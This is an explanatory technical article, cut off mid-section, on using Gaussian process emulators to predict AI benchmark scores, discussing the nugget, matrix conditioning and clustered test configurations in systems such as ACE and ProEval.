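# Gaussian process emulators of expensive AI evaluations, and whether clustered test configurations make their predictions unreliable

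## Gaussian process emulators, correlation matrices and the nugget

An emulator, also called a surrogate by engineers, is a fast statistical model that predicts the result of an expensive computation from earlier runs. Engineers use emulators in place of simulators of tides, car crashes or combustion, which can take hours per run. A common choice is the Gaussian process, which predicts a result and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. Some researchers now apply the same technique to evaluations of AI models, which measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves, because running a full evaluation at every setting of interest costs too much.

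To make predictions, a Gaussian process emulator must invert a matrix of correlations between the tested settings. A well-known problem is that a computer may be unable to invert this matrix accurately when some settings are close together. The usual fix is to add a small number, called the nugget, to the matrix's diagonal. Engineers have argued for decades about how large the nugget should be and whether the data should include such close settings at all. Most were considering simulators that give the same output every time. AI evaluation scores are usually noisy, so it is unclear how much of this argument applies to them.

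### A grid of test configurations

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps, on planning puzzles whose difficulty depends on two numbers. The agent receives a plan of 35 slots, such as a week of courses, with some slots blank. The first number is how many slots are blank ("hidden"), which can be 1, 5, 7, 11, 15 or 21. The second is a "decoy budget" of 0, 2, 4, 8, 10, 15, 19, 21 or 25, which controls how many candidates fit their own slot but break a rule that applies to the whole plan. Each of six domains (courses, meals, travel and so on) contains one puzzle for each of the 54 combinations, 324 in all.

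Each combination is a configuration, one point at which a tester can run the evaluation. Heatmaps of the results show that the stronger models' scores fall as either number rises, while the weakest model scores near zero almost everywhere. The published domain scores are all multiples of 1/54, which suggests pass-or-fail marking. If so, the average for one configuration across the six domains can take only seven values.

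Suppose a tester has run 15 of the 54 configurations and wants to predict the other 39. Yang and colleagues didn't need to predict any because they ran the whole grid, which took between 2 and 28 hours per model on a server with eight H200 graphics processors. But adding three more settings with five values each, such as the prompt, the token budget and the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and memory), would increase the 54 configurations to 6,750. At the same speeds, running them all would take 250 to 3,500 server-hours per model.

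In a Gaussian process, one assumption about correlation determines how far away a tested cell can be and still count towards the prediction for an untested cell, and how to handle two neighbours that provide much the same information. Simply averaging the surrounding cells leaves both questions open.

### The process and its correlation function

A Gaussian process is a probability model over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. For the grid, this means treating the 54 unknown scores as a single draw from a 54-dimensional normal distribution. Three things determine that distribution: an overall mean μ, a process variance σ² that sets how far scores typically are from the mean, and a correlation function that relates the correlation between the scores at any two configurations to the distance d between them.

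The most widely used correlation function is the Gaussian, or squared exponential. The main alternative is the Matérn family, which has an extra parameter ν for smoothness. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, single out two of its members as probably the most interesting for machine learning:

Gaussian: exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Matérn, ν = 3/2: (1 + √3 d/ℓ) · exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

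Matérn, ν = 5/2: (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) · exp(−√5 d/ℓ)

In all three, ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which scores stay similar under the model. The Gaussian function often appears in the computer-experiment literature as exp(−θd²), where each input has its own θ and a small θ means a long length-scale.

For illustration, we rescale both axes of the AgentCE-Bench grid to run from 0 to 1 and arbitrarily set ℓ to 0.3.

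| Two configurations (hidden slots, decoys) | Distance | Gaussian | Matérn 5/2 | Matérn 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 19) and (15, 21) | 0.08 | 0.965 | 0.945 | 0.921 |
| (11, 10) and (15, 10) | 0.20 | 0.801 | 0.728 | 0.679 |
| (1, 0) and (21, 25) | 1.41 | below 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The correlations are similar, but the functions imply quite different degrees of smoothness. A process with the Gaussian function has derivatives of every order, while one with Matérn 5/2 has two and one with Matérn 3/2 has only one. Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein considers infinite smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes and prefers the Matérn family. They also doubt that a finite, noisy data set can distinguish a Matérn function with ν of 7/2 or more from the Gaussian limit.

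The correlation matrix R contains the correlation between every pair of tested configurations. With 15 configurations, R is 15 × 15, with ones on the diagonal. Multiplying R by σ² gives the covariance matrix.

### From tested cells to untested ones

Let y be the list of observed scores, **1** a list of ones of the same length, and r the list of correlations between an untested configuration x* and each tested one. Ranjan, Haynes and Karsten (2010), in *A Computationally Stable Approach to Gaussian Process Interpolation of Deterministic Computer Simulation*, give the standard formulas for the prediction and its variance:

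ŷ(x*) = μ + rᵀR⁻¹(y − μ**1**)

s²(x*) = σ² [ 1 − rᵀR⁻¹r + (1 − **1**ᵀR⁻¹r)² / (**1**ᵀR⁻¹**1**) ]

The prediction is the overall mean plus a weighted sum of the tested scores' deviations from that mean. The list r gives more weight to tested cells near the target, and the inverse R⁻¹ corrects for overlap among the tested cells. If two tested cells each have correlation 0.6 with the target and none with each other, each gets a weight of 0.6. If their correlation with each other is 0.965, each gets about 0.31, so together they count for barely more than one run.

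The leading 1 in the variance formula represents the full uncertainty before any testing. The second term subtracts the uncertainty about the target that the tested cells remove, and the last term adds a little back because the tester has to estimate μ from the same data. The scores y are not in the formula and affect the stated uncertainty only through the estimates of σ² and the length-scale, so a poor estimate of either produces intervals of the wrong width.

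With one tested cell and a known mean, the prediction is the mean plus the correlation times the observation's deviation from the mean. For example, if the mean is 50%, the process standard deviation is 25 points, and a model passed five of six puzzles (83%) at 11 hidden slots and 10 decoys, then a length-scale of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.80 with the cell at 15 hidden slots and 10 decoys. The prediction there is 50 + 0.80 × 33, or about 77%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With a length-scale of 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.14, and the same observation gives a prediction of about 55% with a standard deviation of nearly 25 points.

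If the target is one of the tested cells, r is identical to a column of R, so R⁻¹r is all zeros except for a single one. The formula then returns the observed score exactly, with zero variance. This is called interpolation, because the fitted surface passes through every observation.

### Why the first users wanted interpolation

The method comes from mining. Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, did the early empirical work, and the French mathematician Georges Matheron formalized it in the 1960s. Geostatisticians still call the method kriging. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) applied it to computer programs, treating the output of a computationally demanding deterministic program as if it were one draw from a random process.

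In a companion article, *Designs for Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989) modelled a simulation of propane breaking down under heat, with two uncertain rate constants as inputs and only nine runs as data. They tested their predictor, a quadratic plus a Gaussian process, by running the simulator on a 101 by 101 grid. The predictor's mean squared error was 1.6 to 2.2, depending on which of four equivalent designs they used, compared with 16.3 for an ordinary quadratic fitted by least squares to a standard nine-point design.

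A deterministic simulator gives the same output whenever it runs on the same inputs, so there is no measurement error to smooth away. Its emulator should therefore interpolate, matching every observed output exactly and reporting zero uncertainty at the tested points. Gramacy's chapter *Heteroskedasticity* notes, however, that stochastic simulations are now common in the social, management and biological sciences. For those, an exact fit reproduces the noise along with the signal.

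### Estimating the length-scale and variance

Nobody hands the tester a length-scale. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the values under which the observed scores would have been most probable. For any given length-scale, the best μ and σ² follow from closed formulas:

μ̂ = **1**ᵀR⁻¹y / (**1**ᵀR⁻¹**1**)

σ̂² = (y − μ̂**1**)ᵀR⁻¹(y − μ̂**1**) / n

where n is the number of tested configurations. Substituting these back leaves, up to a constant, one quantity to minimise over the length-scale:

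log|R| + n · log[ (y − μ̂**1**)ᵀR⁻¹(y − μ̂**1**) ]

Here |R| is the determinant of R. The second term, the misfit, measures how implausible the scores are given the correlations in R. Tiwari (2018), in *Hands-on Experience with Gaussian Processes (GPs)*, describes the determinant term as a penalty on complexity. Short length-scales allow very wiggly functions and raise log|R| towards zero, its maximum. Long length-scales restrict the model to smooth functions and make log|R| strongly negative, but the misfit grows if the scores are not smooth.

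No formula gives the minimum, so software searches for it, computing the inverse and determinant of a new R for every length-scale it tries. Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2020), in *Statistical Modelling and Analysis of the Computer-Simulated Datasets*, say this happens "hundreds to thousands of times" per fit. GPfit, one package they describe, starts by default with 200 trial points per input, or 400 for the two-axis grid, before the main search begins. The work per trial grows with the cube of n, but for 54 configurations it is trivial on any laptop. Accuracy is the bigger worry, because the search may try long length-scales at which R is very hard to invert accurately.

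The process variance is also worth estimating from the data. In *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Surrogates*, Gramacy (2020) fitted eight points from a sine wave of amplitude 5 with the variance fixed at 1. The predictions were almost perfect, but the intervals were far too narrow, and near the edges the true curve lay well outside them. Estimating the variance from the same eight points implied an amplitude of about 5.5 and corrected the intervals.

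### Eigenvalues, the condition number and computer arithmetic

A matrix's eigenvalues determine how hard it is to invert. An eigenvector of R is a direction v that R only stretches, so that Rv = λv, and the stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue. A correlation matrix for n configurations has n non-negative eigenvalues, which add up to n because every diagonal entry is 1. The inverse R⁻¹ stretches the same directions by 1/λ, so it amplifies rounding errors most in the direction where R has its smallest eigenvalue. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm is also sensitive to errors in the tiny ones.

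The condition number of a correlation matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. It is 1 when the tested scores are all uncorrelated, and it rises as configurations get closer together or the length-scale grows. As a rule of thumb, solving equations with a matrix whose condition number is 10ᵏ can lose k decimal digits of accuracy. A matrix is near-singular, or ill-conditioned, when its condition number is so large that a computer cannot invert it accurately.

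The largest acceptable condition number depends on the number format. Double precision carries about 16 significant digits. Its machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next number the computer can store, is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and Harshvardhan and Ranjan take the reciprocal, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, as the limit. Beyond it, they warn, solutions become unreliable and the Cholesky decomposition crashes. This decomposition splits the matrix into a triangular factor and its transpose, and is the usual way to compute both the inverse and the determinant. Single precision carries about seven digits, with an epsilon of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so by the same reasoning its limit is only about 8.4 million. This matters for AI work because PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, defaults to single precision.

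### The nugget and jitter

The nugget, δ, is a positive number added to each diagonal entry of R, which turns R into R + δI, where I is the identity matrix. Its effect on the eigenvalues takes one line to prove. If Rv = λv, then

(R + δI)v = λv + δv = (λ + δ)v

so every eigenvector stays where it was and every eigenvalue rises by exactly δ. A large eigenvalue hardly changes in relative terms, while one near zero may grow many times over. Tiwari gives a small example, a matrix of four points in which two have correlation 0.9999. Its condition number is 19,999, and adding 0.01 to the diagonal cuts it to 199.

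A nugget also limits the condition number of R + δI to at most 1 + n/δ, because no eigenvalue of R can exceed n. Gramacy's code adds about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, the square root of the double-precision epsilon. With all 54 AgentCE-Bench configurations, this keeps the condition number below 4 billion whatever the length-scale, well within the double-precision limit. In single precision the same nugget has no effect, because 1 + 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1.

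A nugget this small, added only so that the computation succeeds, is called jitter. A larger nugget represents noise in the observations. Ranjan and colleagues show that adding δ to the diagonal is equivalent to assuming that every observation contains independent random noise with variance δ times the process variance. When Gramacy added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sine wave and observed each of the eight points twice, the maximum likelihood estimate of the nugget was 0.29, which implied a noise standard deviation of 1.24.

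Both jitter and a nugget stop the surface from passing exactly through the data. With jitter, the gap is usually too small to notice. With a nugget of 0.1, the single-cell example from the grid gives 80% at the configuration where the model scored 83%, because the formula treats part of the high score as noise. The standard deviation there rises from zero to 7.5 points for the underlying score, and to about 11 points for a fresh run, which would have its own noise. The main dispute is whether testers should welcome this smoothing or keep it as small as possible.

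Gramacy warns that code should add the nugget δ only to the diagonal of R, even when two observations come from the same configuration and their correlation is exactly 1. Without the nugget, these observations would give R two identical rows, so it could not be inverted. Adding δ treats them as separate noisy measurements of the same underlying score.

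## How Gaussian processes are used to evaluate AI models

The AgentCE-Bench grid gives each configuration two numbers, so the distance between any two configurations is easy to calculate. Most AI evaluations have no such grid. A mathematics benchmark is a list of topics or questions, with no measure of how far "linear equations" is from "integration by parts". To use a Gaussian process, a tester must first give each item a position, and that choice determines which items count as close together.

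Two recent systems use Gaussian processes to evaluate AI models. ACE, from the Vector Institute in Toronto, predicts a model's score on each of 78 mathematical skills. ProEval, from Google DeepMind, predicts results on individual test questions and uses the predictions to estimate a benchmark score or look for failures.

### ACE: predicting scores on mathematical skills

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to write the evaluation. The model divided mathematics into areas and each area into capabilities, then wrote and solved problems for each capability. It also checked the solutions and removed the problems whose solutions it marked wrong. This produced 10 areas, 78 capabilities and 8,529 problems, with 80 to 120 per capability. The researchers reviewed 180 problems by hand and agreed with the automatic check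 on 165.

A model's score on a capability is the share of problems it solves. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 97% on abstract algebra and 17% on Stirling numbers of the second kind, a topic in combinatorics. The ACE study tested every capability to examine the method, but ACE is meant for cases where that would cost too much. According to the study, a single domain can contain thousands of capabilities.

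To give each capability a position, they joined its name, area and a short description into one text. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, converted this into 512 numbers. Gaussian processes work poorly with so many inputs, so the researchers tried two methods of reducing the 512 numbers to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most. t-SNE arranges the points so that each stays near its closest neighbours, and gives much less weight to distances between groups.

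The Gaussian process then treats the score as a smooth function of the two coordinates. After each new test, the software refits the process and chooses the next capability from those still untested. ACE has two rules for choosing:

- Highest variance: test the capability whose predicted score is most uncertain. The authors call this ALM, after work by David MacKay in 1992.
- Largest average reduction: test the capability that would most reduce the average variance over all the remaining candidates. They call this ALC, after work by David Cohn in 1996.

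The second rule needs the variance after a test nobody has run yet. A Gaussian process can calculate it because its variance formula doesn't use the scores once the length-scale and process variance are fixed.

Afkanpour and colleagues first compared the rules on an artificial problem, a fading sine wave with 32 noisy candidate points. Over 200 repeats, the average-reduction rule lowered both the prediction error and the predicted uncertainty faster. They then compared the rules on o3-mini's real scores, using t-SNE to assign each capability a position. They used half of the 78 capabilities as the pool to choose from and the other half only to check the predictions. Selection started with two random capabilities and added one at a time.

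On the held-out half, the prediction error fell similarly under both rules, while the stated uncertainty fell faster under the average-reduction rule. Other models gave similar results. The prediction error is the better measure, since the average-reduction rule chooses tests to reduce the uncertainty and its faster drop is not very surprising. The paper shows the errors only as curves, without giving numbers, and its discussion doesn't compare either rule with choosing capabilities at random or with predicting the average score everywhere. The experiment therefore shows that the method runs on real scores, but not how much testing it saves.

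### ProEval: learning from other models' results

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Gaussian process to individual questions. A question's score is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds, but the process treats these scores as continuous values with normally distributed noise. The system starts from other models' existing results, which it can use in three ways.

**Score features** can be used when earlier models have answered the same questions. The expected score on a question is then the share of those models that failed it, and the covariance between two questions is the sample covariance of those models' results. This covariance replaces a correlation function based on distance.

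A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose five earlier models have answered three questions. Models 1 and 2 failed question A, the same two failed question B, and models 3 and 4 failed question C. Each question has an expected score of 0.4 and a variance of 0.3. The covariance between A and B is 0.3, and between A and C it is −0.2. If a new model fails A and the noise variance is 0.1, then

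prediction for B = 0.4 + 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.85

prediction for C = 0.4 − 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.1) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.10

One test has moved both predictions a long way, and the software has never seen the wording of the questions.

**Raw prompt features** use only the wording. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, as in ACE, and a Matérn function converts distances between the lists into correlations. **Tuned prompt features** first pass the embedding through a small neural network. Training on earlier results selects the network settings that make those results most probable, which should place questions that the same models tend to fail close together.

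Earlier models help only if they resemble the new one. With score features, ProEval therefore groups models by their answers on other benchmarks and uses only those in the new model's group. If fewer than three remain, it gives no estimate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a badly chosen pair of source models could raise the error up to a hundredfold. Grouping had a smaller advantage over simply using every other model. In 78 experiments, the median error was 1.1 percentage points with grouping, which gave no estimate in 17 cases, and 1.3 points with every other model, which gave an estimate in all of them.

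### Estimating a benchmark score from 1% of the questions

The tester usually wants the average over the whole benchmark, not a prediction for each question. Bayesian quadrature, a method for estimating an integral or an average with a Gaussian process, provides this directly. Write m(x) for the current prediction on question x, and k(x, x′) for the covariance that remains between two questions after the tests so far. For a benchmark of M questions,

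estimated average = (1/M) · Σ m(xⱼ)

variance of that estimate = (1/M²) · Σ Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the double sum runs over every pair of questions. ProEval tests next whichever question would reduce this variance most. The reduction from testing x is

[ Σ k(xⱼ, x) ]² / ( M² · [ k(x, x) + noise variance ] )

so a question is worth testing if it has a high covariance with many others. Again the scores do not enter the formula, so a tester can choose a whole batch in advance.

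Huang and colleagues tried this on 16 language models and nine benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test mathematics, reasoning, law or image understanding. In the other four (DICES, DIVE, Jigsaw and ToxicChat), the model judges whether content is unsafe or toxic and is scored on agreement with human raters. Huang and colleagues limited testing to 1% of the questions, or between 7 and 20 tests. The table gives the error in the estimated failure rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points. The last three columns use ProEval's own rule for choosing questions.

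| Benchmark | Tests (about) | Random sampling | Raw prompt features | Tuned prompt features | Score features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 15 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| DIVE | 15 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| GQA | 20 | 5.2 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw | 15 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (law) | 15 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA | 16 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
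| SVAMP | 7 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat | 15 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 6.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 1.5 |

Score features beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks, usually by a wide margin. Raw prompt features did worse than random sampling on seven, and tuned prompt features did worse on five. The paper's statement that ProEval's variants "consistently outperform all baselines" is true only of score features in this table.

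Gemini 2.5 Flash is an unusually bad case for raw prompt features. By a count of the paper's appendix tables for the other 15 models, raw prompt features beat random sampling in 92 of 131 comparisons, and score features did so in 107. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, raw prompt features beat random sampling on eight of nine benchmarks. Score features also did badly in some cases. For Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that behaves unlike most of the others, their error on GSM8K was 29.8 points, against 6.3 for random sampling.

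ProEval's choice of questions involves no chance, so each of its figures comes from a single run, while the random-sampling figures average five runs. One lucky or unlucky estimate can therefore determine a ProEval entry in the table. The raw-prompt results are also odd. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error was lower, at 7.1 points, in a harder setting where no model had results on the benchmark and the process started from a flat guess of 50%, although the paper describes performance as dropping. Seven of the nine raw-prompt figures above also appear in another table whose caption describes a neutral starting guess, but the paper's description of the set-up says that guess is based on similar models' results.

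Random sampling is also a weak baseline when failures are rare. In the paper's table, five of the other GSM8K errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash are exactly 4.2 points, the error that an estimate of zero failures would have if the true failure rate were 4.2%. At that rate, 13 random questions would contain no failures more than half the time, so random sampling would often produce the same useless estimate. The average failure rate of similar models is a much better guess before any testing.

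Most of ProEval's advantage probably comes from that starting guess. The paper reports that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer tests than its competitors to come within one percentage point, and that with score features it often needs only one or two. A single pass or fail gives little information about a benchmark of 1,500 questions. ProEval's rule for choosing questions still helped when it used score features, giving a lower error than random choice on seven of the nine benchmarks for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with only four when it used raw prompt features.

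Huang and colleagues also prove that the estimate is unbiased and derive a bound on its error, assuming that earlier models far outnumber the tests. Their experiments don't meet this condition, as they use 15 earlier models and 13 tests. A denominator in the bound contains the number of earlier models minus the number of tests minus 2, which is zero in this case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and rely on the measured errors instead.

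### Searching for failures

ProEval can also be used to find questions that a model is likely to get wrong. It first discards every question whose predicted chance of failure is too low, then tests the remaining question with the highest variance. Choosing by variance spreads the tests out across the region where failures are likely.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested this way on two benchmarks. On StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, it failed 48% of the questions chosen with raw prompt features, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. On GSM8K the figures were 30% and 7%.

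A fixed benchmark may not contain the most revealing questions, so ProEval can also write new ones. It takes a few questions that score highly under the search rule, tells a language model that these are likely to cause failures, and asks for a harder one of the same kind. Another version assigns each new question a topic, such as shopping or history, and asks the language model to apply the pattern of the difficult examples to that topic. It chooses topics by balancing those that have produced failures against those it has rarely tried.

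When Gemini 3 Pro wrote new mathematics questions with examples to guide it, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 21% to 31% of them, compared with 7% when Gemini 3 Pro had no examples. The advantage was smaller and less consistent on StrategyQA, where the failure rates were 26% to 40% with examples and 30% without. Some of these failures may come from flawed questions, since the writer's own answers were wrong for 8 of the 80 questions checked. The authors argue that these errors make their failure rates too low rather than too high. The tested model also answered seven of those eight questions wrongly, and it reached the right answer to the other through flawed reasoning.

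### Where clusters come from

The positions in ACE and ProEval have no minimum spacing, unlike points on a grid, and several features of the two systems put configurations close together.

The way Afkanpour and colleagues assign positions to capabilities produces clusters. They found that t-SNE gave more distinct clusters than PCA, with capabilities from the same area close together. They treat this as a success, because a Gaussian process can only predict an untested capability from related ones if they are nearby. But capabilities that are close together also have nearly identical rows in the correlation matrix, which makes the matrix hard to invert. With 78 capabilities in 10 areas, a typical cluster has about eight members. The text used to position each capability also includes the name of its area, so capabilities in the same area share some words whatever their content.

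The final list of capabilities contains near-repeats, even though o4-mini was told in capital letters to make new capabilities distinct and was given the names of the existing ones. The list has "epsilon delta limits" under calculus and "epsilon delta proofs" among the proof topics, as well as both "eigenvalues and eigenvectors" and "eigenvalue methods". An evaluation with thousands of capabilities would probably contain many more such pairs.

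Whether test configurations in a cluster are too close together depends on their spacing relative to the length-scale, the distance over which scores vary. Stretching the whole t-SNE map tenfold would therefore change nothing if the fitted length-scale also grew tenfold. If scores followed a smooth trend across the whole map, the fitted length-scale would be long and every cluster would be tight by comparison. Large score differences within clusters would lead to a short length-scale.

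Two questions that the same earlier models failed, like A and B in the example above, have identical score features and therefore identical rows in the covariance matrix. With five earlier models there are only 32 possible patterns of pass and fail, so a benchmark of 1,319 questions must contain many repeats. With 15 models there are 32,768 patterns, but on an easy benchmark most questions will share the pattern in which every model succeeds. These questions have zero variance, so the process predicts with certainty that the next model will also succeed, and testing them never gains anything under ProEval's rule.

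Searching for failures also tends to select similar tests. Huang and colleagues measured the variety of the selected questions using the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the embeddings of 100 questions. This is closely related to the determinant of R in the likelihood, and it falls towards zero when some questions are almost the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, random selection scored 1.00 on both benchmarks, while the search for failures scored 0.70 to 0.75. The range of topics did not narrow much, so the crowding seems to come from similar questions within topics. With raw prompt features, the selected questions were spread slightly more evenly over topics than the random ones.

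Bayesian Red Teaming, an older system that used Gaussian processes in 2023 to search for prompts that cause harmful output, had the same difficulty. According to Huang and colleagues, it needed an explicit penalty on overlapping wording to keep its prompts varied. ACE could have this difficulty too if testers changed its goal. The ACE paper suggests that testers looking for a model's strongest capabilities could choose tests by high predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty. Tests chosen this way would return to regions where scores are already high.

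Generated questions are another source of clustering. Huang and colleagues say that questions written from examples often imitate them, so examples about counting apples lead to more questions about counting apples. They assign topics to prevent this, but their measurements suggest that examples are not the main cause of repetition. Questions written from examples scored between 0.95 and 0.99 for variety, while those written with no examples and no topic scored only 0.57 on StrategyQA and 0.78 on GSM8K. A language model apparently repeats itself more when it receives the same request each time than when it receives changing examples. Afkanpour and colleagues inspected their problems by hand and also report that many within a capability were alike in structure or concept. Such similarity would affect the matrix in a system like ProEval, where every question has its own row, but it doesn't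 in ACE, where all the problems in a capability count towards a single score.

### Which selection rules avoid near-duplicates

Rules that choose the next configuration by its variance tend to avoid points close to those already tested. If the mean is known, a single noise-free test of one configuration reduces the variance at another to 1 − ρ² times its previous value, where ρ is the correlation between the two. In the AgentCE-Bench grid with a length-scale of 0.3, the cells at 15 hidden slots with 19 and 21 decoys have a correlation of 0.965. Testing one leaves only 7% of the variance at the other, so a rule that chooses the highest variance will select almost any other cell first.

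The three variance-based rules in ACE and ProEval differ in how much they value a second test inside a cluster of correlated configurations. Neither paper works through an example with a cluster, so the one here applies their formulas to a hypothetical case. Suppose eight configurations have a correlation of 0.95 with one another, a ninth has no correlation with any of them, and all nine have a variance of 1. The tester has run one of the eight. The table shows the value each rule gives to a second test inside the cluster and to a test of the ninth configuration. Each rule chooses the option with the larger value.

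| Rule | No noise: cluster | No noise: ninth | Nugget 0.3: cluster | Nugget 0.3: ninth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance (ACE) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Largest reduction in total variance (ACE) | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Largest reduction in the variance of the summed score (ProEval) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 0.77 |

The highest-variance rule selects the ninth configuration with or without noise. The total-variance rule also selects it without noise, but returns to the cluster once the nugget exceeds about 0.25, because a second noisy measurement there improves the predictions for all eight members. ProEval's rule returns to the cluster even without noise, because it is designed to estimate the average score, and the cluster makes up eight ninths of that average.

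Returning to the cluster isn't a mistake, and it may do little harm to the matrix. If the correlation within the cluster is 0.99 instead of 0.95, and there is no noise, ProEval's rule also moves on to the ninth configuration, because a second test in the cluster would add far less (0.32 against 1.00). With a nugget of 0.1, the rule returns to the cluster. In this example, the rules repeat very similar tests only when the model assumes substantial noise, and then the nugget keeps the smallest eigenvalue well above zero. Variance-based selection is therefore unlikely to produce a near-singular matrix on its own.

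The search for failures is less protected against clustering. It uses variance only to rank the questions that pass its threshold, so if most of the likely failures are in one small region, it will keep testing there even when variance is much higher elsewhere. The step that picks examples for the question writer can also choose several neighbouring questions, because it takes the highest-ranked questions all at once without updating the variance after each choice.

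Test configurations can also be close together when no selection rule chose them. ACE starts from two random capabilities, which could be neighbours. A tester might also run a complete benchmark and fit a Gaussian process afterwards, perhaps to predict results for other prompts or models. The data then include every cluster in the benchmark.

### What the papers report about the matrix

A reader would need to know the correlation function, length-scale, noise variance, any jitter and, ideally, the condition number to judge whether closely spaced configurations caused numerical problems in either system. The papers give few of these details, though both teams have published their code.

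In their formulas, Afkanpour and colleagues add a noise variance to the diagonal, as one would add a nugget. They call the squared exponential "a common choice" of correlation function in their appendix, but don't state whether they used it. The choice matters because, at the same spacing and length-scale, the squared exponential generally gives a much worse-conditioned matrix than a Matérn function. They also give no value for the noise variance or the length-scale, and don't mention jitter or a condition number.

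Huang and colleagues use a linear covariance function for score features, so the covariance of two questions is the sum of the products of their corresponding features. For both kinds of prompt features they use a Matérn function, but don't give its smoothness ν. They describe learning the noise variance from earlier results, but don't report its value or any length-scales, jitter or condition numbers. They do add 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal of a matrix, but that matrix is part of the measure of variety, not the Gaussian process.

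The mathematics of the score-feature version nevertheless shows that it cannot run without noise. To save time, Huang and colleagues avoid inverting the matrix of tested questions, whose rank is limited by the number of earlier models. They invert this one instead:

I + ZZᵀ / σₙ²

where σₙ² is the noise variance and Z holds the features of the tested questions, one column for each. The matrix has one row for each earlier model, so at most 15 in these experiments. Every eigenvalue of ZZᵀ is zero or positive, so every eigenvalue of the sum is at least 1, even if two tested questions have identical features. The largest eigenvalue grows as the noise variance shrinks, however, and at zero the formula breaks down. Whether the calculation is accurate therefore depends on the noise variance, which the paper does not report.

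## What happens when two test configurations nearly coincide

The smallest case that shows the problem has only two tested configurations. If their correlation is ρ, then R has ones on its diagonal and ρ in the other two places. Its eigenvectors and eigenvalues are

R · (1, 1) = (1 + ρ) · (1, 1)

R · (1, −1) = (1 − ρ) · (1, −1)

The direction (1, 1) moves both scores up or down together, and (1, −1) moves them apart. As the configurations approach each other, ρ approaches 1, so the eigenvalue for (1, 1) approaches 2 and the eigenvalue for (1, −1) approaches zero.

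Let a be the distance of the average score from the mean μ, and b half the gap between the scores, so that y₁ = μ + a − b and y₂ = μ + a + b. Inverting R divides each part by its own eigenvalue. For an untested configuration whose correlations with the two are r₁ and r₂, the prediction is

ŷ = μ + a · (r₁ + r₂) / (1 + ρ) + b · (r₂ − r₁) / (1 − ρ)

The last term divides the gap by a number close to zero. This is correct for a smooth function without noise, because the gap shrinks as the configurations approach each other and the term approaches an estimate of the slope. But noise in the scores doesn't shrink as the configurations get closer, so the division magnifies it.

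### How a two-point gap becomes a prediction of 850%

Suppose a tester runs two almost identical prompts, 0.001 apart on an axis from 0 to 1. The scores are 0.70 and 0.72, a gap that chance alone would often produce with 100 problems per score. The emulator has a mean of 0.71, no nugget, and the correlation function exp(−d²), a Gaussian with a length-scale of about 0.71.

The emulator has to pass through both scores, so it fits a slope of 0.02 / 0.001, or 20 per unit. For a configuration at distance 0.5, on the side of the higher score, the formula gives

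ŷ = 0.71 + 10,000 × (0.77958 − 0.77880) ≈ 8.5

on a scale that ends at 1. At the same distance on the other side, the prediction is about −7.1.

The arithmetic is accurate here. The condition number is about 2 million, so double precision keeps roughly ten of its 16 digits. Even single precision gives about 8.4. The next table repeats the calculation with the same two scores at other spacings.

| Distance between the pair | Condition number, no nugget | Prediction, no nugget | Prediction, nugget 0.05 |
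|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.78 | 0.722 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 1.49 | 0.712 |
| 0.001 | 2 million | 8.5 | 0.710 |
| 0.0001 | 200 million | 79 | 0.710 |

When the two configurations are 0.001 apart, a nugget of 0.05 raises the divisor from 0.000001 to 0.050001, which reduces the slope almost to zero. A much smaller nugget, about 0.00003, would be enough to keep this prediction below 1.

The stated uncertainty depends on the process variance. If the tester fixes the process standard deviation at 25 points, the emulator predicts 850% with a standard deviation of only 7.5 points. If the tester instead estimates the variance from the same two scores, the process standard deviation is 1,000 points and the prediction is 850% with a standard deviation of 300 points, which reflects the uncertainty better but is no more useful.

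### Rounding, failed likelihoods and false slopes

A near-singular matrix can cause three different kinds of harm, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

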